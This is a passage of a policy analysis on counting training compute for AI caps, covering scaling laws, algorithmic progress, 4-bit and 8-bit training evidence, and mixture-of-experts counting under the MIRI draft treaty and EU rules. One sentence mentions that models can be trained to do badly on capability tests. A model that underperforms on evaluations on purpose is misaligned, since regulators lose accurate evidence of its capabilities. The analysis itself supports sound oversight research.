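A count of training operations can be good enough to rank models without being good enough to limit how dangerous they are. If better algorithms double what every developer gets from each operation, the most advanced models still rank highest. That is acceptable for the Commission, because it does not treat the "high-impact capabilities" in the AI Act as a fixed level. Under the MIRI draft, however, the same improvement would let developers train more dangerous models within the cap.

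A fixed threshold also works poorly for a ranking, because more models pass it each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) has a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. Even the higher threshold, which Erben and colleagues recommend, would by then cover at least four times as many models as they want to scrutinise.

### What scaling laws establish

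Scaling laws are regularities that connect the compute used in training with a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Kaplan and colleagues found that, when developers choose the size of the model well, the loss follows a simple rule:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. This is good evidence that more operations produce a better predictor, as long as the model's design and training method stay the same.

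The evidence that compute tracks risk is much weaker. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, although on some of these, still larger models did better again. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and whether it helps attackers more than defenders. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute to risk, compute and risk would have a correlation of only about 0.5.

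A legal limit may weaken these links further. Casper and colleagues quote the economist Jón Danielsson: "Any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes." Researchers fitted the scaling laws to models whose developers had no reason to keep the count low. Under a cap, developers would look for improvements that the count leaves out.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

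Better algorithms and data reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues (2025) used a threefold reduction per year, a rate from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. The table applies that rate to a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

| Years after the cap starts | A run at the cap matches an original run of | Cap needed to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 |
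| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^22 |

After four years, the cap would have to fall almost to 10^22 FLOP, the level below which the MIRI draft requires no monitoring. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research into better algorithms as well as the size of training runs. They worry even more about sudden advances. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the average rate. Steady progress would give governments time to lower the cap, but a jump of that size might not.

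Effective compute is an attempt to put this progress into the count:

effective compute = operations performed × efficiency gain since a reference model

If a developer needs only a third as many operations as before to match the reference model, each operation counts as three. This conversion factor is based on capability, but it applies to whole training methods, not to single operations.

The result depends on the measure of capability. A new method might reach the same loss with half the compute, and the same score on a mathematics test with a tenth. The efficiency gain would then be a factor of 2 or 10, a larger gap than the one between GWP20 and GWP100. Heim and Koessler think effective compute is useful inside companies, which can run the necessary comparisons, but advise regulators against using it for now. Before training, a developer can only forecast it, and an outsider might need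 access to trade secrets to check it.

They also point out that a regulator may not need to lower a threshold as fast as algorithms improve, because society may learn to defend itself against a given capability, which would make the same model less dangerous than it was a few years earlier. This argument is reasonable for a threshold that selects models for evaluation, but it is weaker for the MIRI treaty, whose drafters fear a danger that nobody could adapt to afterwards.

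### Improvements after the main training run

Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, used to account for most of what a model could do. Developers now add a great deal in post-training, which includes fine-tuning (further training on carefully chosen examples) and reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers). Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, while fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent to the number of operations. An operation in fine-tuning can therefore add as much capability as hundreds of operations in pre-training.

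Heim and Koessler nevertheless recommend counting only pre-training, because scaling laws describe that stage and because companies fine-tune the same model many times. When they wrote this in 2024, the largest share of compute they knew of for fine-tuning a language model was about 14 per cent. Their argument is weaker if developers use much more compute in the later stages. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original training compute. At roughly that point, they find a statistically significant improvement in performance of about 2 per cent.

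A finished model can also perform better if it does more work each time someone uses it, for example by reasoning for longer or trying several answers and choosing the best. This work, called inference, doesn't count towards training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated how much training compute a developer could save with each technique while reaching the same performance.

| Technique | Saving in training compute |
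|---|---|
| Enlarging an existing model instead of starting again | 20 to 76 per cent |
| Reusing what an existing model has learned | up to about 10-fold |
| 100 to 1,000 times more inference | about 100-fold |
| 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more inference, for mathematics and coding | 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold |

By these estimates, a model trained at the MIRI cap of 10^24 FLOP could match one trained with 10^26 if its users paid for enough inference. This conflicts with Heim and Koessler's expectation that later improvements would not let a model catch up with one trained on orders of magnitude more compute. The estimates are rough because they come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes. The savings in training compute also have limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023,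 might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference.

The 5-fold to 20-fold gain from post-training and the 100-fold saving from inference are not independent, so it is not safe to multiply them. The two estimates partly cover the same techniques, and reinforcement learning can teach a model to make better use of long reasoning. Together they still make it hard to give a training operation a fixed value, because the capability the operation adds depends on what the developer does next and on how much computing the user buys later. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* points out that a threshold that included inference would depend on how people use the model and not only on the model itself.

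Erben and colleagues conclude that pre-training compute correlates less strongly with capability than it used to, but that compute is still the best proxy available before a model is released. They add that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier, so a counting rule fixed in a treaty could quickly become outdated.

### Hooker's criticism and the defence of a first filter

The AI researcher Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), she argues that the link between compute and risk is very unclear and shifts quickly, and she concludes that thresholds written into law as fixed numbers are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Part of her evidence is that many techniques greatly improve a model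 without adding to its training compute.

Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk", but think Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. A regulator needs some way to choose which models to examine, and the alternatives do this worse. Capability tests give different results depending on how the tester words the questions, and a company can train a model to do badly on them. The tests also come too late to influence how the developer trains the model. Compute is known in advance, and a developer who cuts it without changing anything else will usually get a weaker model.

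Hooker's criticism still describes compute well, and the growth of inference has strengthened it, but it does not refute the case for a filter. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that a badly placed threshold for registering models would mostly mean extra paperwork for some companies. It adds that rules restricting what companies may do with a model require carefully weighing costs and benefits.

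Heim and Koessler state a similar principle, that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and more provisional the requirements attached to it should be. A cap fits this principle badly because it attaches a ban to the crudest measure. Scher and colleagues would reply that they have no better option, because a capability test needs a trained model and they want to stop before a dangerous model exists. This is a strong argument for limiting something measurable in advance and for setting the limit low. It gives much less guidance on conversion factors, since the drafters acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would become dangerous.

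### The missing independent scale

Climate scientists can check a conversion factor against independent evidence. They measure air and ocean temperatures, and their models calculate the warming from each gas without first converting it to CO2e. Lynch and colleagues could therefore show that GWP100 misrepresents steady methane emissions, and the IPCC can attach a range of uncertainty to each value. People still disagree about how harmful a given amount of warming is, but they measure it on the same scale.

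There is no agreed scale of AI capability or danger against which to calibrate a FLOP. Heim and Koessler mention three competing tests of mathematical ability alone, and Erben and colleagues describe the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk as poorly understood. If one government gave an 8-bit operation a factor of 0.5 and another gave it a factor of 1, neither could prove the other wrong by measuring danger.

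Loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, is the nearest substitute for a measure of danger. Researchers can train the same model in two number formats and compare the losses, so they can at least measure a conversion factor based on loss. But loss is more like radiative forcing than temperature, because it comes early in the chain from training to harm. A regulator who used it would still have to assume that two models with equal loss are equally dangerous.

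## Counting operations at different numeric precisions

Researchers now have plenty of material for comparing number formats by loss. As recently as 2024, Meta trained its Llama 3 models with 16-bit numbers. Many developers have since moved to 8 bits, and in 2026 NVIDIA published two large language models that it trained mostly with 4-bit numbers.

### How a chip stores a number

A floating-point format divides its bits into three groups. One bit gives the sign, the exponent bits set the scale, and the fraction bits give the digits:

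value = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^exponent

Extra exponent bits widen the range of numbers a format covers, and extra fraction bits put those numbers closer together. The last column of the table gives the number nearest to 2.7 that each format can store.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | 2.7 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2.70000005 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 2.6992 |
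| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 2.7031 |
| FP8 (E4M3 version) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 2.75 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

FP4 has only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits but divide them differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why most developers of language models prefer BF16. Training produces gradients, numbers that indicate how to adjust each parameter, and many of them are too small or too large for FP16. Developers who use FP16 have to multiply the loss by a number such as 1,024 before computing the gradients, then divide the gradients by the same number. BF16 rarely needs this scaling because it has the same range as FP32.

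With few fraction bits, small changes disappear. Between 2 and 4, BF16 can store only multiples of 1/64 (about 0.016). If training adds 0.001 to a parameter of 2.7031, the result rounds back to 2.7031, and a thousand such steps leave the parameter unchanged. Developers therefore keep a master copy of the parameters in FP32 and add the changes to that.

With few exponent bits, small numbers round to zero and large ones are capped at the format's maximum. Short formats deal with this by giving each block of numbers a shared scale factor. In NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, a block has 16 numbers, which are divided by the scale factor so that the largest becomes 6. If the largest number in a block is 0.03, the scale factor is 0.005. A value of 0.011 then becomes 2.2, which rounds to 2 and converts back to 0.010. A value of 0.001 becomes 0.2, which rounds to zero.

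Each NVFP4 scale factor takes 8 bits, so a "4-bit" number occupies 4.5 bits of memory. MXFP4, a 4-bit format from an industry group, the Open Compute Project, shares one scale factor among 32 numbers, so each number takes 4.25 bits. A rule that weights operations by bit length should state whether these extra bits count.

### Why a training run mixes formats

A training run that a developer calls 4-bit usually does some of its computation at higher precision, because training can fail otherwise. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, put every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model into NVFP4. After about 300 billion tokens the training diverged, meaning the loss rose instead of falling. The same recipe was stable when they kept the last 15 per cent of the network in BF16.

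NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists the formats in one of the company's own large 4-bit runs:

- NVFP4 for most of the matrix multiplications
- an 8-bit format for one part of the Mamba layers (a cheaper substitute for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another), because too many of its values rounded to zero at 4 bits
- BF16 for the final 15 per cent of the network, the attention layers, the layers that turn tokens into numbers, and a few others

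NVIDIA's 4-bit method also keeps the master parameters in FP32. It rounds gradients up or down at random, because rounding to the nearest value can bias them in one direction. For example, a gradient of 2.7 becomes 3 with 70 per cent probability and 2 with 30 per cent, so the average is still 2.7.

Bit-weighting is harder to apply when a run mixes precisions. If 85 per cent of a run's operations use 4 bits and the rest use 16, the average weight is 0.85 × 0.25 + 0.15 × 1, or about 0.36, instead of the 0.25 it would be if every operation used 4 bits. The developer would have to record the precision of every layer, and an inspector would have to check those records. Under equal counting, neither needs to know the precision if they calculate the total from the model's design.

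### Peak speed and realised speed

Chips have a higher peak speed when they compute with shorter numbers. According to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), compared with 16-bit BF16 numbers, the company's Blackwell chips multiply matrices twice as fast with 8-bit numbers and four times as fast with 4-bit numbers.

Whole training runs gain much less. NVIDIA measured the following speeds on its B200 chips, in trillions of operations per second per chip.

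| Format | Speed in training | Compared with BF16 | Peak compared with BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1,165 | 1 | 1 |
| FP8 | 1,547 | 1.33 | 2 |
| MXFP8 (FP8 with a scale factor per 32 numbers) | 1,540 | 1.32 | 2 |
| NVFP4 | 1,850 | 1.59 | 4 |

Faster arithmetic shortens only the part of the run that consists of that arithmetic. Chips also spend time moving data, waiting for one another, converting numbers between formats and working on the layers that stay in BF16. If a share p of the original running time speeds up by a factor s, the whole run speeds up by:

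speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

The FP8 and NVFP4 results both fit a p of about 0.49. At that value, even infinitely fast 4-bit arithmetic would only roughly double the speed of the run. The match is probably partly a coincidence, because NVIDIA processed more text at a time in the NVFP4 test and kept the last four layers in BF16.

Other runs gained less. *Dory1.0-4B* (Fishman, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a 4-billion-parameter model on about 4.5 trillion tokens was about 20 per cent faster in NVFP4 than in BF16. NVIDIA has estimated that the 8-bit method used for DeepSeek's models, which had to apply its scale factors in software, was 38 per cent faster than BF16.

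If a regulator wants the count to reflect hardware use, weighting operations by bit length is a poor fit because it would credit developers with a far larger saving than they get. Under that method, a 4-bit operation counts as a quarter of a 16-bit one. Weighting by actual chip time, it would count as about 0.63 of a 16-bit operation based on NVIDIA's tests, and 0.83 based on the run by Fishman and colleagues.

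### Four rules for the same operations

Equal counting, which gives every operation a factor of 1, is the most common rule. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that "any numerical operation be counted the same regardless of precision", and includes operations on whole numbers. The European Commission writes that "all operations should be counted equally, independently of floating-point precision".

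Weighting by bit length appears in research and in export controls, where Total Processing Performance uses it to rate chips. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, extended the usual formula for training compute in this way:

cost = (6 ÷ 16) × parameters × tokens × bits

At 16 bits this is the familiar 6 × parameters × tokens, and at 4 bits it is a quarter of that.

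The MIRI draft counts a run's operations in two ways and applies the limit to "whichever is higher". The first total is the number of FP16 operations that the run is "equivalent" to, and the second is the unconverted number of operations in whatever format the developer used.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote another draft treaty with a cap of 10^24 FLOP. It defines FLOP as "single-precision (32-bit) floating point operations" and does not mention other formats. Read literally, the cap applies only to 32-bit operations. A more sensible reading is that operations in other formats also count, after conversion to 32-bit equivalents, perhaps by bit length.

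The table shows the totals each rule gives for a run of 10^24 operations that all use the same precision. Totals are in units of 10^24, so any total above 1 exceeds a cap of 10^24.

| Rule | 4-bit | 8-bit | 16-bit | 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bit length, with 16 bits as the reference | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| MIRI draft, converting by bit length | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
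| Miotti and Wasil, only 32-bit operations count | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Miotti and Wasil, converting by bit length | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

Under the MIRI rule, high precision raises the total above the plain number of operations, but low precision can't lower it below that number. A run that used only 32-bit numbers would reach the cap after 5 × 10^23 operations. This would affect few developers, since hardly anyone now trains a large language model that way. Scher and colleagues assumed 8-bit training when they estimated the cost of runs of different sizes.

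Read literally, Miotti and Wasil's treaty would exempt almost every modern training run. They almost certainly did not intend this, but a company's lawyers might still argue for it. Converting by bit length would let a developer perform 2 × 10^24 operations at 16 bits, or 8 × 10^24 at 4 bits, before reaching a cap of 10^24.

The MIRI draft doesn't define "equivalent", and the obvious definitions give different conversion factors. A 64-bit operation would count as four 16-bit operations if measured by number of bits, but as about 15 if measured by time on an H100. If "equivalent" means an equal contribution to the model's capability, the factor might be close to 1. The missing definition doesn't matter at low precision, because the plain count applies whenever the factor is below 1.

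It is also unclear whether "whichever is higher" applies to each operation or to the whole run. For a run with 9 × 10^23 operations at 8 bits and 10^23 at 32 bits, comparing the totals gives 6.5 × 10^23 FP16-equivalents and 10^24 plain operations, so the count is 10^24. Comparing operation by operation gives 9 × 10^23 for the 8-bit part and 2 × 10^23 for the 32-bit part, or 1.1 × 10^24 in total. The run complies under the first method and exceeds the cap under the second.

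A single multiply-accumulate can also involve two precisions. Blackwell chips multiply 4-bit numbers but add up the products at higher precision, ending in FP32. If the additions count as 32-bit operations, 10^24 operations in a nominally 4-bit run count as 1.125 × 10^24 under the MIRI rule. The draft avoids this problem when it rates chips by using the bit length of the numbers being multiplied. Its definition of FLOP should use that bit length too.

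### What the first scaling laws for precision predicted

Equal counting depends on the claim that precision barely affects how much an operation adds to a model's capability. The first large attempt to measure this effect gave some support to bit-weighting instead.

Kumar and colleagues trained 465 small language models, with 30 to 220 million parameters, on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. They checked the resulting formula on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. They found that lower precision acts like a reduction in the size of the model:

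effective parameters = parameters × (1 − e^(−bits ÷ γ))³

The constant γ measures how sensitive the model is to rounding. The expression is cubed because rounding separately affects the parameters, the intermediate results, and the stored data that attention uses.

Combined with the bit-weighted cost, this formula implies an optimal precision. Halving the number of bits lets a developer use twice as many parameters at the same cost, but each parameter contributes less. Kumar and colleagues put the optimum at 7 to 8 bits and warned that going below 4 bits would require models more than four times as large.

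A γ of 4 reproduces that optimum and can be used to estimate conversion factors. A model would keep 95 per cent of its parameters' effect at 16 bits, 65 per cent at 8 and 25 per cent at 4. To match a 16-bit model on the same data, a 4-bit model would need about 3.7 times as many parameters, and therefore 3.7 times as many operations. Each 4-bit operation would then be worth 0.27 of a 16-bit one, close to the 0.25 it would get if weighted by bit length. An 8-bit operation would be worth 0.68.

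Kumar and colleagues cautioned against relying on their numbers. Their models were small, they fitted the formula to integer formats, and they rounded only in the forward pass. They also kept the model design fixed, although developers often change the design to suit low precision, and they measured loss but not performance on tasks.

Later work found a different optimal precision. *QuEST* (2025) introduced a better way to train with rounded numbers and found that 4 bits gave better results for the resources used than any higher precision. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that the earlier formula differed significantly from measured results at low precision. The formula it proposes instead accounts for exponent bits, fraction bits and block size separately, so two formats of the same length can have different values. There is still little theory behind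 any of these formulas, and *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes the understanding of the subject as "predominantly empirical".

### What larger 8-bit and 4-bit runs found

In 2025 NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens twice, once mostly in a 4-bit format (NVFP4) and once mostly in an 8-bit format (FP8). By the usual formula, each run took about 7 × 10^23 operations. For most of the training, the 4-bit model's loss was less than 1 per cent higher than the 8-bit model's. The gap widened to slightly more than 1.5 per cent near the end, while NVIDIA was reducing the learning rate.

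The two models did about equally well on most tests. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 per cent and the 8-bit model 62.62. The 4-bit model was slightly ahead in mathematics, at 86.9 against 86.2, and behind in coding, at 56.7 against 59.5. NVIDIA suspects that noise in the coding tests explains at least part of that difference.

NVIDIA also compared 8-bit and 4-bit training with BF16. It trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens, using three combinations of model and dataset, and gave each model four standard tests. The average score was 62.3 for BF16 and both versions of FP8, and 62.4 for NVFP4. Individual scores ranged from 2.3 points below the BF16 score to 4.1 above, so the tests could easily miss a small loss of ability. But they do rule out a drop close to the one the 2024 formula would suggest for a 4-bit model.

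By 2026 NVIDIA was using 4-bit training for its main models. Nemotron 3 Super has 120 billion parameters, uses about 12 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 25 trillion tokens in NVFP4, a 4-bit format. In a smaller model of the same family, 4-bit training produced about three times as many gradients of exactly zero as BF16 did, because of rounding. NVIDIA tested switching Super to 8 bits after 19 trillion tokens. The switch lowered the loss but brought no lasting improvement on any test, so NVIDIA finished the run at 4 bits.

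The larger Nemotron 3 Ultra uses 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) calls this run the largest demonstration so far of stable and accurate training in NVFP4. At three points, NVIDIA copied the partly trained model, continued training the copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and compared the losses. They differed by less than 0.4 per cent on average. This is weaker evidence than two full runs, because it doesn't show how the model would have turned out if trained in BF16 from the start. A second full run at that scale would have been extremely expensive.

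#### Turning a loss gap into a conversion factor

A gap of 1 per cent sounds negligible, but loss falls so slowly with compute that it can represent a lot of training. Under the rule that Kaplan and colleagues found, loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05). To remove a given gap, a developer would have to multiply the number of operations by:

extra compute = (1 + gap)^20

One divided by this number is a rough conversion factor for the operations in a 4-bit run. The baseline in the table is BF16, except for the 12-billion-parameter model, where it is FP8.

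| 4-bit run | Loss gap | Implied factor |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.4% | 0.92 |
| 30-billion-parameter model, 1 trillion tokens | 0.81% | 0.85 |
| 3-billion-parameter model, 64 billion tokens | 0.84% | 0.85 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, 1 trillion tokens | 1.2% | 0.79 |
| 12-billion-parameter model, 10 trillion tokens | 1.5% | 0.74 |

The 30-billion and 8-billion results come from Agrusa and colleagues, who kept the last 15 per cent of each network in BF16. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) reports the 3-billion result, from an experiment that also used 4 bits for attention and the optimiser (the part of the program that updates the parameters).

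These factors may be too high. When NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model in both 4-bit formats, its loss was about 2.5 per cent higher than with BF16 in MXFP4 and 1.5 per cent higher in NVFP4. Under Kaplan and colleagues' rule, MXFP4 would need 22 per cent more training to match NVFP4's loss, but it needed 36 per cent more tokens. If loss always fell that slowly with extra training, the factor for the 12-billion-parameter model would be about 0.63 instead of 0.74.

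The same experiment is a problem for any rule based only on the number of bits. MXFP4 and NVFP4 both use 4-bit numbers, but one needed over a third more operations than the other to reach the same loss. The training method matters even more. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares ten low-precision recipes on an 8-billion-parameter model after 160 billion tokens. The best recipe ended 0.87 per cent above the BF16 loss and the worst 6.53 per cent above it, which implies factors of 0.84 and 0.28. Each factor comes from a single noisy measurement, but the range is too wide for noise to explain.

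A cap mainly concerns developers who can use the best recipes, and those recipes keep improving. Agrusa and colleagues cut the gap by 0.24 percentage points on the 8-billion-parameter model and by 0.36 on the 30-billion one, without changing the number of bits. The gap may also shrink as models grow. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that, in a series of models with 10 to 324 million parameters, the penalty for 4-bit training fell as compute rose, although it did not vanish. If that trend continues at larger scales, the factor would be closer to 1 for runs near a cap.

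Equal counting is therefore more accurate than bit-weighting in these tests. It probably overvalues the operations in a good 4-bit run by 10% to 50% as measured by loss, and by too little to detect on most tests of ability. Bit-weighting gives those operations a weight of 0.25, which undervalues them by a factor of about three. There is little sign of any penalty for 8-bit training.

Much of this evidence comes from NVIDIA, which sells the chips that make 4-bit training worthwhile and so has an interest in its success. But it has released the Nemotron models, so outsiders can test their capabilities. Researchers elsewhere could contribute most by comparing 4-bit training with BF16 over a full run of several trillion tokens, because recipes that look equally good early on can produce different results later. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes did not stabilize until well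 after 150 billion tokens.

### What each rule rewards

Under a bit-weighted cap of 10^24, a developer who trains in BF16 can perform 10^24 operations. One who moves 85 per cent of the operations to 4 bits can perform almost 2.8 × 10^24. Even after a discount for the higher loss, using the factors of 0.74 to 0.92 from the table, the second run is worth 2.0 to 2.5 times as much training as the first. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, this change of number format is equivalent to eight to ten months of algorithmic progress.

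Bit-weighting could decide whether Nemotron 3 Super exceeds the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 operations. The usual formula puts its pre-training at about 1.9 × 10^24 operations, but the weighted count would fall below the cap if at least 63 per cent of those operations used 4-bit numbers and the rest used 16-bit numbers. Nemotron 3 Ultra, at about 6.6 × 10^24 operations before weighting, would exceed the cap even if every operation used 4-bit numbers.

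The reward for using lower precision would grow with each new lower-precision format. *QuEST* reports stable training with 1-bit parameters and intermediate results. Models trained that way are less efficient than 4-bit ones, but a bit-weighted cap of 10^24 would allow 1.6 × 10^25 1-bit operations, and a better training method could make them worth using. Someone would have to notice this and change the rule before developers exploited it.

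Under equal counting, every operation counts the same toward the cap whatever its precision, so a developer can use shorter numbers to finish sooner or spend less, but not to perform more operations. At the cap, the rule slightly favours longer numbers. A developer whose run uses the whole allowance, and who has spare chips, could switch from 4 bits to BF16 and gain as much as it would from 8 to 35 per cent more training, though the run would be slower. For a government that wants to limit capability, this is a much smaller loophole than the one created by bit-weighting.

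Counting all operations equally also has a weakness at high precision, because one high-precision multiplication can replace several low-precision ones. For example, multiplying 2,003 by 4 gives 8,012, which contains the answers to both 2 × 4 (8) and 3 × 4 (12). In principle, a developer could pack pairs of 4-bit numbers into 32-bit ones in the same way and halve the number of multiplications counted. This would be far too slow to be attractive on current AI chips, but a cap limits the number of operations, not the time they take. The MIRI draft would count each 32-bit operation as two, which would cancel the gain from packing two numbers together.

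## Counting sparse, skipped and repeated operations

A rule has to specify which operations to count, whatever weight it gives each one. The operations a model's design requires are rarely the same as the ones its chips perform. Chips multiply by zeros that can't change the result, and they repeat calculations when there wasn't enough memory to store the answers. For a single run, the two counts can differ by a third, and in extreme cases by a factor of ten.

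### Mixture-of-experts models

In an ordinary, or dense, language model, every parameter helps process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces many of its layers with sets of smaller networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) describes how this works. A small component called the router scores each expert for the token. The highest-scoring experts process it, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by their scores. During training, the software also steers tokens towards underused experts so that a few don't process most of the tokens.

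Suppose a model has 64 experts in each layer and sends each token to four of them. The experts hold 32 billion parameters across all layers, and the rest of the model holds 2 billion. Each token then uses 2 billion parameters from the experts and 2 billion from the rest, so only 4 billion of the model's 34 billion parameters are active. The table applies the formula 6 × parameters × tokens to this model and three others, each trained on 10 trillion tokens.

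| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dense model | 4 billion | 4 billion | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| Mixture-of-experts model | 34 billion | 4 billion | 2.4 × 10^23 |
| The same model with looped layers | 34 billion | 13 billion | 7.8 × 10^23 |
| Large dense model | 34 billion | 34 billion | 2.0 × 10^24 |

The formula gives the right number of operations only if "parameters" means active parameters, and Erben and colleagues recommend counting only those. The European Commission defines the term as the total number of parameters, but restricts the formula to dense models. A company that overlooked the restriction would report 2.0 × 10^24 operations for a mixture-of-experts run that took 2.4 × 10^23, and might conclude that it had broken a cap of 10^24.

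Routers add very little to the operation count. If the invented model has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, its routers hold about 8 million parameters, or 0.2 per cent of the active ones. The Frontier Model Forum lets developers ignore routers, as long as all such approximations together change the total by less than 5 per cent.

Looped models need the opposite correction because they send each token through the same layers several times. In the table, 3 billion of the 4 billion active parameters process each token four times, so the model does as much work as one with 4 + 3 × 3 = 13 billion active parameters. Counting each parameter once would understate the run's compute by a factor of more than three. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) counts every pass and reports that a looped model with 1.3 billion parameters matched an ordinary mixture-of-experts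 model with 2.9 billion on reasoning tests when both used the same training compute. In that comparison, at least, the number of operations was a better guide to reasoning ability than the number of stored parameters.

### Whether the active count understates a sparse model

The mixture-of-experts model in the table would almost certainly be more capable than the small dense model, although both have the same training compute. Several recent studies help estimate how much more capable.

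Sarkar and colleagues at Amazon trained mixture-of-experts models with up to 2.7 billion active parameters and 79 billion in total. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's loss from its design and the amount of training data. For any fixed number of operations, the predicted loss fell as the share of inactive parameters rose, up to about 98 per cent, the limit of their data. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) had found the same trend.

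Their formula also gives a rough value for the extra parameters. Suppose a model has 1 billion active parameters and experts a quarter as wide as an ordinary layer, and is trained on 100 billion tokens. Its predicted loss is 1.88 with 2 billion total parameters and 1.77 with 20 billion. Both runs take 6 × 10^20 operations, but the smaller model would need about four times as many tokens to match the larger one's loss.

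In *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026) reached a similar result with smaller models, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters. Total parameters accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in loss, and active parameters for only 64 per cent. Every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so active parameters were in effect a measure of training compute. Compute therefore predicted loss less well than total model size did. These percentages depend on which designs the researchers chose to train, but the formula they fitted is easier to compare with other work. It implies that a model with ten times as many experts, and the same number active, has a loss about 6 per cent lower. Under the rule that Kaplan and colleagues found for dense models, reducing loss by that much would take nearly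 four times as much compute.

Chen and colleagues at Meta compared sparse and dense models on 14 tests of ability. Their sparse models beat larger dense ones while using only a third as many active parameters. If both kinds train on the same amount of text, the sparse model needs a third of the operations.

An operation in a sparse model may therefore be worth three or four in a dense one. That gap is large enough to matter for a cap, but counting total parameters would overcorrect by multiplying the invented model's compute by 8.5. The right factor also depends on the model's design. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) cites a 2022 finding that the benefit of extra experts declines sharply above 256, and notes that the benefit differs between tasks. Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than those near a cap, although *Generalization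 and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) mentions work with similar findings on models above 50 billion parameters.

It seems better to count only the operations actually performed and treat sparsity as algorithmic progress, which a regulator can offset by lowering the limit. Leading developers already use mixture-of-experts models widely, so a lower limit would be unfair to few of them. But a cap based on what older, dense models could do is likely to permit models several times stronger, in terms of compute, than intended.

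A cap may also push developers towards sparser models. Sarkar and colleagues estimate that on 512 chips their sparsest designs take up to 1.7 times as long per operation as their densest, partly because the chips have to send tokens to experts on other chips. The sparsest design was therefore not the best one for a fixed number of chips and a fixed deadline. A developer who had reached a limit on operations but still had chip time to spare would not have that reason to avoid the sparsest designs.

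### Structured sparsity and the doubled datasheet rate

Some chips can also skip work within a single matrix. In the 2:4 pattern, at least two of every four consecutive numbers are zero. *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) explains that the chip stores only the numbers it keeps, each with a two-bit index that records its position. The chip uses the index to pick out the matching numbers from the other matrix in the multiplication.

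For example, suppose the chip has to multiply the parameters (0.9, 0, 0, −0.4) by the inputs (2, 5, 1, 3) and add up the products. The full calculation has four multiplications, two of them by zero. The chip performs only 0.9 × 2 and −0.4 × 3, and gets the same answer, 0.6.

The chip can process a matrix in up to half the time by skipping multiplications, though its circuits do no more of them per second than before. Manufacturers quote a doubled rate because they count the skipped multiplications as well. For 16-bit numbers, an H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second without the sparsity pattern and about 1,979 trillion with it. Its peak for 8-bit arithmetic without the pattern is also 1,979 trillion, so readers can't tell from that figure alone which of the two it describes.

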